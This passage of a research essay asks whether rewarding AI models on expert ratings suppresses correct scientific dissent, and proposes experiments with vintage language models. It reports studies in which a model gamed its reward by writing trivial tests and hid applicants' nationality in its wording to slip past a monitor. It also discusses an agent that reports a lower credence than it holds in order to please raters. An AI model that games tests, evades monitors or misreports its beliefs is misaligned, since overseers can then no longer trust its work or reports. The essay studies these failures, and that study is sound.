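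Some evidence suggests that models recognise good answers more easily than they produce them. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions in the manner of particular writers between 1831 and 1930. They then gave each model a multiple-choice question that included its own poor answers and the genuine historical text. Reasoning models could usually identify their own answers as the weaker ones. Imitating a historical writer is very different from judging a theory of ulcers, though, and the gastroenterologists of 1984 failed to recognise the right answer even though they didn't have to produce it.

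In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that AI developers are building "very obedient students". Wolf was an excellent student himself, but found to his surprise that he was a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent new ideas and found it hard to question what he had read in books. He thinks AI developers are repeating this pattern. He wants models that can ask new questions, which is production, and can also challenge what they learned in training, which an agent needs to do to take a dissenter seriously.

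Wolf doesn't separate two possible causes of this obedience. A model may side with the consensus because most of its training text does, or because raters later rewarded it for doing so. If the training text is the main cause, changing the reward will not help much. Researchers could distinguish the two causes with a vintage model, because they can question it before and after it is trained on ratings.

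### The missing experiment

A brief search in October 2026 found no published experiment that trains a vintage model on the ratings of a judge from the same period and then tests it on rejected claims. The search was too narrow to rule one out. The parts mostly exist, and the experiment could go like this:

1. Choose a vintage model whose cutoff falls while a dispute is still open. Check it for leaks using facts that nobody could have worked out in advance, such as the names Vine and Matthews. Asking whether the sea floor spreads is a poor check, because a good reasoner might guess it.
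2. Make a judge from a second model with the same cutoff, and instruct it to rate answers as a recognised specialist of the time would.
3. Collect dossiers on correct and mistaken dissents. Each should contain the dissenter's best paper and the critics' best reply in their original words, since a modern summary would probably favour the side that won.
4. For each dossier, ask the untrained agent whether the claim is true, how probable it is, what experiment to run and what to do in the meantime.
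5. Train one copy of the agent on the judge's ratings of its answers to other questions, and another copy on outcomes.
6. Ask all the copies about the dossiers again, and count the correct and mistaken dissents each one supports.

The judge is the hardest part to get right. The training data for a model trained on everything printed before 1931 includes newspapers and novels as well as geology journals, and much of it was already old by then. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so its imitation of a 1913 expert may be badly out of date. Extra training on specialist journals from the ten years before the cutoff should help.

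Historians could then compare the judge's ratings with recorded opinions. The judge should be harsher on Wegener when it plays an American geologist of 1928 than when it plays a European one, since the published abstracts from the petroleum geologists' symposium show that difference. Underwood and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism. On passages with missing sentences or phrases, talkie picked the genuine period text 40 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for a modern model more than five times its size. But commercial modern models did better when models had to write their own answers.

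The agent should be more capable than the judge. Approval training suppresses a correct dissent only if the agent believes it more than the raters do. If the agent and judge were both copies of talkie, they would mostly agree, so the ratings would have little to suppress and the experiment could find no effect for that reason alone. Developers could use a larger vintage model as the agent, or let the agent reason at length about the dossier while the judge gives a quick verdict. Before training, they should check that the agent gives at least some of the correct dissents a clearly higher credence than the judge does.

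Friedl and colleagues' theorems imply that the effect may also depend on whether the training questions include disputed claims. Training one copy of the model with such claims and another without them would test this directly. The dossiers should not include any dispute used in training.

The copy trained on outcomes needs outcomes that it doesn't already know but that were known by the date of the test. The Ranke-4B models, built by a team of economic historians, could make this possible because they have several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could reward one copy of the 1913 version for correctly predicting the results of experiments published between 1914 and 1928. They would train a second copy on the same predictions, but reward it based on a 1913 judge's opinion of how likely each one was. Both copies would then read the drift dossier of 1928. Any difference between them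 should come from the reward, because everything else is the same.

That is a big advantage over comparing a vintage model with a modern one. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5 to see whether doing so changed their view of the morals of the past. They point out that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. GPT-5.5 is also larger and better at holding a conversation, and either difference could affect the result. The closest thing to a proper control is a model that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but the quality of the text still differs.

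Suppose that before training the agent backs 50 per cent of correct dissents and 5 per cent of mistaken ones. If the figures afterwards are 20 and 2 per cent, training on approval has made the agent more cautious, but it is still ten times as likely to back a correct dissent as a mistaken one. If they are 20 and 5 per cent, it has also become worse at telling correct dissents from mistaken ones. The test would need several hundred mistaken dissents to distinguish these results.

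A fall in support for correct dissents would be easier to detect, because the agent's response to each dossier can be compared before and after training. If the agent stops supporting six of 20 correct dissents and starts supporting none of the others, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Researchers should still repeat the training several times, since the agent's support can shift in a single run for reasons unrelated to the judge.

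It would also be worth training another copy with a modern judge instructed to rate like a geologist of 1928. If that copy were more favorable to correct dissents than the copy trained with the vintage judge, the difference would show how much hindsight a modern judge introduces and how far to discount experiments that rely on modern judges.

### Which disputes have enough text?

Continental drift suits the test best of the three main cases, because several existing models have training data that ends at dates when specialists were still arguing about it.

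| Dispute | Useful cutoffs | Existing models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand washing | About 1848 to the early 1860s | None; the nearest stops in 1875 | Little text, and in the wrong language |
| Light quanta | 1905 to about 1922 | TypewriterLM, Ranke-4B (1913) | Weak at science |
| Continental drift | About 1928 to 1965 | talkie (1930), later Ranke-4B models, Hla's pre-1964 model | Weak at science; mostly English text |
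| Ulcers | June 1984 to about 1993 | None | Copyright |

Talkie's cutoff is two years after the petroleum geologists published their volume on continental drift. Hla has also trained a model on text from before 1964. Its cutoff is a few months after Vine and Matthews published their idea about magnetic stripes and about two years before others confirmed it. Much American text from between the two cutoffs is free to use, because works published before 1964 lost their copyright after 28 years unless the owner renewed it. Researchers could ask both models the same questions. A good agent should think drift considerably more likely in 1963 than in 1930, while one that merely repeated the specialists might hardly change its estimate.

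For hand washing, the closest model is TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. Those texts run too late, since nearly all the Viennese obstetricians had privately accepted hand washing by 1864. They also come from the wrong place, because British doctors had few objections to chlorine washing. The model also failed all of Luo and colleagues' questions about events before its cutoff under the strict measure. A fair test would need German and French medical journals from the 1840s and 1850s, and there may not be enough of them to train a capable model.

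The ulcer dispute has the opposite problem, because medical text from the early 1980s is plentiful but mostly under copyright. Luo and colleagues also list families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, all too late for this dispute. A developer with licences from the main medical publishers could train a suitable model.

Mistaken dissents need matching dates too. N-rays would be useless for testing talkie, because its training data may well include accounts of Wood removing the prism. Historians would have to find theories that specialists had rejected by 1930 but that nobody had yet decisively disproved. One candidate is the Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch's 1923 claim that growing cells give off rays that make other cells divide. Some laboratories had reported confirming it and others had failed to, but it would qualify only if most biologists already rejected it. Finding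 a few hundred such cases for a single cutoff would take a great deal of work, which is probably the main reason to start with a smaller study that looks only for large effects.

Instead of using old text, researchers can keep hindsight out by testing a model on a discovery made after its training ended, as Wolf suggests. *InquiTree* (2026) did something similar with 30 scientific papers, and nearly every AI agent did worse on papers published after its training cutoff. The later papers may have been harder, but the result fits the suspicion that memory inflates scores on older science. Researchers can use the strongest current models with this approach, but scientific disputes can take decades to settle, so very few correct dissents will have been vindicated in the months since a model's cutoff.

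Another option is to invent the science. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes how ARIA, a British research agency, placed an AI system in five simulated worlds with hidden laws unlike those on Earth. The system had to discover the laws by experiment because it couldn't have read about them. ARIA didn't include any experts, but researchers could add simulated ones who believe a false theory of the world, use their ratings to reward the system, and see whether it still reports the law it has found. They could make hundreds of such worlds and make the dissenter wrong in most of them. But the researchers would have to choose how stubborn the experts are and which experiments the experts would approve, so the result would depend on assumptions that can be checked only against the historical cases.

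## Where do today's frontier models depend on expert ratings?

Developers of frontier models combine human approval with rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they rarely publish how much weight they give each. Experts influence these models in at least three ways. Their judgements can serve as a training reward, they can set the benchmarks that developers try to improve on, and they can write the answer keys used to mark a model's answers. In each case, a model can lose marks for correctly disagreeing with experts, but only a training reward directly changes what the model says.

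### Checklists written by experts

In 2025, researchers at the data company Scale AI described a training method called rubrics as rewards. Each question comes with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and each item is worth points. A second model scores the answer against the checklist, and the total becomes the reward. Experts can write the checklists, or a language model can draft them from a reference answer.

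A gastroenterologist writing such a checklist in 1984 might have given five points for recommending an acid-reducing drug and two for advising the patient to stop smoking, and taken off four for telling her she had a bacterial infection. An answer that gave the usual advice and added that someone should run a trial of antibiotics would have kept all seven points, because the checklist has no item about trials. A checklist scores only what its author thought to include, so an agent can sometimes raise a minority view without losing points, though it gains none for doing so.

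OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses checklists of this kind to measure models. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for marking a chatbot's replies in 5,000 health conversations. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but OpenAI also published a version with 34 broader criteria that several physicians had agreed on, such as when a reply should send someone to emergency care. Agreement among raters doesn't remove a mistake they all share. Some conversations deal with uncertain evidence, so a reply that admits doubt can score well.

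GDPval, which OpenAI also published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set tasks from their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the models' results with a human's without knowing which was which. GDPval has little bearing on rejected claims, because an accountant who prefers one spreadsheet to another isn't taking sides in a scientific dispute.

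OpenAI presents both benchmarks as ways to measure models, which is not evidence that it trains on the scores. A benchmark can still influence a model if the developer keeps whichever version scores best. But choosing the best of ten versions influences a model much less than the many thousands of small adjustments that training makes.

### Who marks the answer key?

Some rewards and tests depend on expert opinion even though a computer does the marking. For a biology question, the computer checks each answer against the one written by the expert who set the question, and that expert is sometimes wrong.

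*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known sets of very hard questions for language models. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions and answers, and the organisers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. This kept the exam hard, but it probably also concentrated the errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers. If the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Unless reviewers catch the errors, the share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent.

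According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's biology and chemistry answers against published research and judged about 29 per cent of them incorrect or misleading. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required a full accuracy check.

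FutureHouse's method of checking answer keys against the literature catches careless mistakes, but it can also flag a correct answer that contradicts most published research. In June 1984, when most published research blamed ulcers on acid, an auditor using this method would have accepted "excess acid" and marked "bacteria" as an error.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba rechecked the whole exam. They passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, some because experts could not agree. The 1,832 that did not pass were not all wrong, since the checkers set aside anything ambiguous. On questions where the original problem or answer was faulty, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repairs. Part of that gain must come from clearer wording,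 but the models had probably been right in some cases where the answer key was wrong.

Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and used extreme disagreement with the answer key to flag questions for review. Training on expert approval instead treats an agent's disagreement with experts as the agent's mistake. Experts still made the final decision on every question in the review, so it could more easily correct one expert's slip than a belief the whole field shared.

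Official recommendations can also serve as an answer key. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, compared the output of 35 models with all 142 US Preventive Services Task Force recommendations in force in May 2025. This comparison measures agreement with current recommendations, which can change. In 2016 the task force left women in their forties to decide for themselves about mammograms, and in 2024 it advised them to have one every two years. Judged this way, a model that kept giving the 2016 advice would have been right before the 2024 change and wrong after it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues had listed yearly mammograms for the same women as a practice that trials had overturned.

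### What scientists reward in an AI's ideas

HealthBench and GDPval mostly concern routine work. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists rate new hypotheses from an AI, which is closer to the ulcer case. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review). About two thirds of the preprints were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry.

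For each paper, a language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background but left out the authors' own hypothesis. The researchers then had 26 models propose hypotheses, and asked each author to rate five of them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. That is only about one scientist for every 18 papers, but those who replied were similar to those who didn't in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI.

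Scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. Each extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. An idea rated one point lower for probability therefore needs about two and a half extra points for novelty to make up for it.

They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even among ideas they had rated equally on the other three measures. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. The coefficient of 1.28 is the effect of a full unit of similarity, roughly the gap between unrelated texts and identical ones. A more realistic increase of 0.2 adds about 0.26, slightly less than the 0.31 that one extra point for probability adds.

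The raters' preference for ideas like their own doesn't show that scientists punish dissent, since those ideas may or may not agree with the consensus. If Barry Marshall had taken part in 1984, the same preference would have led him to favour an AI that blamed ulcers on bacteria. The raters had also just finished papers on their own hypotheses, so they may have had good evidence for them. Preferring probable ideas isn't an error either, since a scientist has only a few years to spend on any project. It does harm only when scientists misjudge which ideas are probable, as they did with ulcers.

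Being willing to adopt an idea is also a stricter test than approving of it. A gastroenterologist in 1984 might have refused to spend her own career studying stomach bacteria but still approved of someone in Perth doing so.

Highly cited scientists were less willing than other scientists to adopt AI ideas, although both groups rated the quality of the ideas about the same. A developer who asks the most eminent specialists "would you use this?" may therefore get lower scores that don't reflect a lower opinion of the idea. Asking how likely the idea is to be true should avoid this problem.

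The other result concerns null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect. Human scientists rarely proposed them, and every model proposed them even less often. Yet "this standard treatment doesn't work" is a null hypothesis, and the reviews of medical reversals suggest that this kind of dissent is right fairly often. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' lower rate to the published literature, which contains few negative results for a model to learn from, so raters may not be the cause.

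They then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings, using the Bradley–Terry method, which is standard in RLHF. The table gives the share of pairs in which each automated judge picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
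| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| The same model, comparing the two ideas directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The two trained models' figures are for their own fields. Results were sometimes lower in chemistry and medicine, where there were fewer ratings. For comparison, conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61 per cent of the time, though they were judging whole papers. In the last row, an existing AI judge did nearly as well as the trained models when it compared ideas directly, which weakens the claim that such judges are useless. But Bao and colleagues found that rewording the request changed the results of direct comparison.

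Specialists' opinions of unproven ideas are therefore regular enough for a machine to learn, at least roughly. The "probability" column measures how well a judge predicts what scientists consider probable, and most of these ideas are still untested by experiment. An agent trained with this model as its reward would be trained on approval, like the one that told the physician 5 per cent.

### When the experts change their minds

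Once experts accept a correct dissent, an agent trained on their ratings should accept it too. Researchers have tested whether real models keep up with such changes in medicine.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose verdicts had changed in reviews by the Cochrane Collaboration, an international organisation that pools medical evidence and updates its conclusions. The models were asked whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking one of the three verdicts at random. Their scores on the latest verdicts were also close to chance, so the test shows that the models had learned little about these questions and gives only weak evidence that they favoured outdated answers. Many of the changes also weren't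 reversals. Most often, the evidence had been insufficient and later became strong enough to support or refute the claim.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, offer better evidence that models keep giving outdated answers. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from clinical guidelines that had changed. Each had one answer from the current guideline, one from an older guideline, two plausible wrong answers, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 71 per cent of the time and the older one 15 per cent, five times as often as the two other wrong answers combined (3 per cent).

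The models were also less accurate on newer guidelines, and the decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at their training cutoff. Guan and colleagues think this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training text. Vladika and colleagues found a similar pattern in the training data of one open model, where the oldest Cochrane reviews were mentioned most because there had been more time to cite them. The training text is therefore the likely cause here, and ratings from up-to-date specialists would help to correct the problem. A model trained only on medical writing up to 1995 would have learned from several decades of papers about acid and one decade about *Helicobacter*.

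Giving the model the new guideline doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, providing each old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that replaced it. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98 per cent of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 92 per cent, but included every change in only 78 per cent.

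Keeping outdated advice probably accounts for only a minority of the missing 20 points. Zeng and colleagues examined a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. It fully incorporated 58.5 per cent of the revisions and kept outdated advice in only 5.9 per cent. More often, it left out a condition or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Two clinicians checked 300 of its answers and considered 144 incomplete, 61 of which they judged clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence reduced the outdated advice to 4.3 per cent, but had no clear effect on completeness.

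Qwen3-4B was most likely to keep old content when the guideline had changed how strongly it recommended something or how certain it was. It did so in 10.7 per cent of those cases, against 3.0 per cent when the guideline had simply added a recommendation. Early progress on a correct dissent usually looks like a change in certainty. In 1988, after the Perth trial, a good adviser would have moved the bacterial theory from about 5 per cent to perhaps 30 without changing its verdict, and a model might easily miss an update of that kind. (GPT-5 extracted the revisions and marked most of the answers, so some errors may be its own, though its marks mostly agreed with the clinicians'.)

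A perfect score on any of these tests would show that a model follows expert opinion promptly. The physician in June 1984 needed more than that, but such a model would have helped a patient a lot in 1995, when many doctors still prescribed only acid-reducing drugs.

### When a proof can overrule the experts

Mathematicians can settle disputes by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, an option gastroenterologists lack. A program can then check that every step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of who wrote the proof. A developer can therefore reward a model for a valid proof even if every mathematician in the field expected the theorem to be false.

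A proof checker could have helped Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher who in 1952 published a solution to a problem in number theory that dated back to Gauss. Specialists thought his proof had a serious gap and mostly ignored it. In the late 1960s, after other mathematicians had solved the problem, Harold Stark showed that the gap was minor. Heegner had died in 1965. A proof checker would have rejected his paper as written, but it would have shown exactly which step was missing, and his critics could then have argued about that step instead of dismissing the whole proof.

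In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. Many came with machine-checked proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Readers can rely on the checked proofs without trusting OpenAI, but they need a specialist's opinion of the rest.

Even after a program checks a proof, experts have some work left. They have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, because the program can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. They also decide whether the result is interesting, because a model rewarded only for valid proofs could produce thousands of true but uninteresting statements.

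No program can check that bacteria cause ulcers. The proof checker Lean could verify the statistics in the Perth trial, but not whether the patients who cleared the infection were healthier to begin with. The closest thing medicine has to a proof checker is a well-run trial, which takes a year or more and needs approval before it starts. Progress on proof-based rewards therefore doesn't remove the need for expert opinion in medicine or geology, and models may become much better at disagreeing with mathematicians than with doctors.

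### What developers say they want

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training its Claude models. The document says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies.

Under this norm, a model would answer the physician's question in June 1984 with something like 20 or 30 per cent, regardless of what the gastroenterological societies thought. In South Africa in 2000, it would contradict the government and agree with almost every AIDS researcher. The norm is good for a model that weighs evidence well, but a model that weighs it badly could use the same norm to justify siding with Peter Duesberg.

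OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly covers how to present contested facts. Under it, a model should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those with reliable sources behind them, and avoid false balance by giving each view space in proportion to its support. In 1984, a model doing this would probably have explained acid at length and the *Lancet* paper briefly. That would have helped the physician by showing her that the question was open. But if "support" means the number of specialists on each side, the answer would have given her their opinion and not the model's own estimate.

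Neither document is evidence of how the models behave, and Anthropic warns that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". Training a model to follow such a norm is also hard, because specialists who give a claim a 5 per cent probability will mark down a model that gives it 30 per cent. The sentence about official bodies therefore has little effect unless the specialists can set aside their own opinions or the developer scores the model in some other way.

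Anthropic also says that, on its current understanding, training a model on a narrow rule can have wide effects by changing how the model sees itself. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, may come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". If this is right, marking a model down for unorthodox medical answers could also make it less willing to give unorthodox answers about geology, and rewarding it for a few well-argued dissents could make it more willing to dissent in fields where it knows much less.

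Tests that ask models to grade the strength of evidence are not encouraging, although they cover other models. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on medical claims graded from very low to high support. When asked to state the grade, the models did no better than chance. He then trained a simple statistical tool to read the grade from the models' internal activity. When comparing a claim of one grade with claims of the others, the tool ranked them correctly about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

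In Tayebi Arasteh's controls, the tool relied largely on wording and failed when he moved it to a new topic or grading system. This suggests that the model isn't privately aware of how strong the evidence is and withholding it, as the agent does when it keeps its credence of 0.7 and reports 0.05. The signal was also at least partly separate from whether the claim was true. The claims he used included 395 practices that had good support until trials overturned them, so a strong grade doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

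*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026), on guidelines for bowel disease, raises the related worry that a model may turn a cautious recommendation into definite advice. Guideline panels often word recommendations cautiously because the evidence is weak, and a doctor who sees only the model's version won't learn of that doubt. An approval-trained agent in 1984 might similarly have reported that the researcher David Forman called Marshall's wider claims crazy, but left out that he thought them worth trying to disprove.

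### One adviser for a whole profession

In 1984 the physician could have asked three colleagues about bacteria and received three different answers. If those colleagues all consult the same model today, they will give her the same answer. Whether that is worse depends mainly on how good the answer is and how quickly anyone would notice a mistake.

Suppose that 1,000 doctors each get 10 per cent of difficult treatment decisions wrong, independently of one another, while a model gets 5 per cent wrong. If every doctor follows the model, the average number who are wrong on any one question falls from 100 to 50. This is a large benefit and should weigh heavily in any decision about using such a model. But all 1,000 doctors are now wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions, with none of them doing something different.

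A single adviser could also spread a correct answer much faster. Doctors took years to adopt the NIH panel's advice of February 1994, but a developer who updated a widely used model that month could have reached most of them within days. The same speed would have helped spread hand washing.

The case against uniformity is strongest before anyone knows the answer, because differences in practice produce evidence. If both Vienna clinics had followed the same advice about who should examine patients, Semmelweis would have had no gap in deaths to explain. Suppose a region in 1988 had 20,000 ulcer patients, and doctors gave 400 of them antibiotics against the usual advice. If the antibiotics cleared the infection in all 400, about 84 would relapse within a year, compared with about 336 of 400 similar patients on acid-reducing drugs. Anyone who kept records could see the difference, although they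 would still need a trial to rule out other explanations. If those doctors stopped prescribing antibiotics on the advice of a trusted AI model, there would be nothing to compare. The same danger arises in Zollman's model, in which scientists stop testing an unpopular treatment.

Uniform advice would also have removed differences between countries. British doctors were using chlorine before the news from Vienna arrived, and European geologists were more open to continental drift than Americans were. The effect of a single model would have depended on whose ratings it learned from. With ratings from British doctors, it might have saved several hundred women a year in Vienna, but ratings from Viennese professors might have led the British to stop washing.

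Using models from different companies may restore less variety than one would hope. Kohli's nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses that different models proposed for the same paper and found no evidence that hypotheses from one company's models were more alike than those from different companies' models. However, models that reason before answering produced a wider range of ideas than models that don't.

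Bao and colleagues also simulated a field of research in which AI makes scientists more productive but gives their studies some errors in common. Each study's estimate is

estimate = true effect + shared error + individual error

Extra studies, like extra raters, average out individual errors but not shared ones. In the simulation, some use of AI was better than none, but beyond a certain point more of it reduced what the field knew. That point came sooner in mature fields, which already had plenty of studies. The field's knowledge score fell from 0.76 to 0.47 if AI also discouraged scientists from reporting that something had no effect. The researchers chose how strongly AI use increases the shared errors, so the simulation shows only that the harm is possible.

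Their evidence from real papers is suggestive at best. Among 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share whose abstracts report no null results had been falling for years, then rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many scientists began using language models around then, but other things changed too, and the data don't identify which papers had undisclosed help from AI.

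Doctors who share an AI adviser could keep some of the benefits of variety by varying treatments deliberately. When a model's predictions don't clearly favor either of two accepted treatments, it could suggest one to a randomly chosen half of the doctors who ask and the other to the rest. Hospitals could then record the results with patients' consent. In 1988, this would have produced a larger and fairer comparison than the Perth trial within a year. But the specialists overseeing the model would first have had to agree that antibiotics were an acceptable treatment for ulcers, and many would have disagreed.

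## Which ways of rewarding an AI would have let correct dissent through?

In 1988 specialists could have kept an AI adviser from recommending antibiotics for ulcers by giving the recommendation low ratings. A developer could have tried at least six ways of making such dissent harder to block, though each can also let mistaken dissent through. The AI could earn its reward from results, or from ratings that experts give years later. Experts could rate its methods instead of its conclusions, think for longer before rating, or listen to two AIs argue. Or the developer could leave the ratings alone and hope that a capable model corrects its raters' mistakes.

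### Rewarding results

An outcome reward depends on what happens to the patients, so the experts' beliefs don't affect it. In Vienna, the reward could have been based on honestly counted ward deaths. For ulcers, the natural measure is the share of patients whose ulcers haven't come back after a year. At the relapse rates in the Perth trial, 20 patients whose infection had cleared would have had about four relapses, and 20 who were still infected about 17, so an agent could have learned which treatment to recommend from a fairly small number of patients.

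The timing of the score matters, though. Acid-reducing drugs healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, so an agent scored on healing alone would have had little reason to look for a better treatment. The agent would also have needed a doctor willing to prescribe the first antibiotics.

Geologists in 1928 had almost no measurements that could test continental drift. If the Atlantic widens by 3 centimetres a year, it grew by about 1.2 metres between 1928 and 1968, too little for the astronomical methods of Wegener's day to detect. Rewarding an AI for predicting what fieldwork would find, such as which rocks would turn up on the coast of Brazil, would often have failed to distinguish drift from the rival theory of sunken land bridges, because supporters of both would have made many of the same predictions.

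Outcome rewards also carry a safety risk, because an agent may get the result in a way its overseers didn't intend and don't understand. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward went up, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had kept back.

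In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. The model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't detect this.

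Their remedy, MONA, brings overseer approval back. The software trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, and that reward includes the overseer's own forecast of how useful the step will be later:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its future usefulness

The overseer must not base this estimate on the step's actual outcome. With the same ratings as before, the MONA model scored lower on the measured reward but wrote better programs.

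Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would probably never learn a move like the one DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Antibiotics for ulcers looked like a blunder to most gastroenterologists in 1984, so MONA would have suppressed them too. The researchers intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer check, and don't recommend it for today's.

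The conflict between safety and correct dissent may be less severe than this suggests. MONA rules out rewarding the agent afterwards for what its action achieved, but it doesn't seem to rule out the overseer learning from the results. Klein could have approved hand washing for June as an easy trial, read the death counts, and rated it more highly for July. Since July's approval wouldn't reward the agent for what it did in June, training gives it no reason to tamper with June's count. Klein would still have had to approve the first month.

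### Waiting for better-informed ratings

Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given after a simulated purchase, so the ratings were available within moments. In a scientific dispute, the equivalent ratings would come from experts after the evidence had settled the question. A developer could combine these late ratings with immediate ones, and the decision model shows how much weight the late ones need.

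Let a share s of the reward come from late ratings and the rest from immediate ones. The agent has a credence of p = 0.7 in the bacterial theory, so it expects the late raters to side with the theory with probability 0.7. Today's experts give it q = 0.05. The expected rewards are

asserting the claim: 0.7s + 0.05(1 − s)

denying the claim: 0.3s + 0.95(1 − s)

Asserting the claim brings more reward when 0.4s > 0.9(1 − s), which means s > 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. More than 69 per cent of the reward must come from ratings given after the matter is settled. For any p above 0.5 and q below it, the threshold is (0.5 − q)/(p − q), which is 82 per cent for an agent with a credence of 0.6. An agent with a credence below 0.5 would, correctly, never assert the claim.

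Much smaller shares of late ratings help with the other responses. Under squared error, the agent's best report is sp + (1 − s)q, so an even split between late and immediate ratings raises it from 0.05 to 0.375. Experts with a credence of 0.01 would refuse to approve the trial of antibiotics, which has a cost of 2 and a possible benefit of 100. If late raters judge the proposal by the benefit it brought, a late share of about 1.5 per cent makes the trial worth proposing.

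Late ratings are hard to use because experts can take decades to change their minds, and developers now replace their models within months. The wait was about 10 years for ulcers, from the *Lancet* paper to the NIH panel. It was over 30 years for hand washing, from 1847 until most obstetricians accepted germ theory, although private ratings might have turned by 1864. For continental drift it was over 50 years, from Wegener's first paper to about 1968. Developers could use late ratings only for questions that resolve quickly, and hope that a model that learns to predict how shoppers will rate its answers once they know more can also predict this for geologists.

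If experts refuse to test a claim, there may also be no late rating at all. Lykoudis's treatment was in that position for decades.

Farquhar and colleagues add a reason to distrust ratings that depend on consequences. They had a separate, fixed copy of the model decide each loan, and scored the rewritten applications by how well it decided. Even with training on one step at a time, the model again learned to hide nationality in its wording. They cite Liang and colleagues' method as an example of feedback with this weakness. Waiting for the results gives a rater more information, but it also lets an agent that can influence the results influence the rating.

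### Rating methods instead of conclusions

Experts who disagree about a claim can still agree about what would test it. A rater could estimate how likely a proposed trial is to succeed if bacteria cause ulcers, and how likely if they don't, without judging whether they do. Estimates of 90 and 5 per cent would make success 18 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. A sceptic with a credence of 0.01 in the theory and a believer with a credence of 0.7 can both arrive at this ratio. A reward based on the ratio would not depend on q, the rater's credence in the theory.

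The developer could also reward the agent for stating beforehand what would change its mind. Semmelweis would have scored poorly, because he kept adding sources of infection to his theory. An agent could have done better in 1847 by promising to give up the theory if half the examiners washed their hands for six months and their patients still died as often as the others'.

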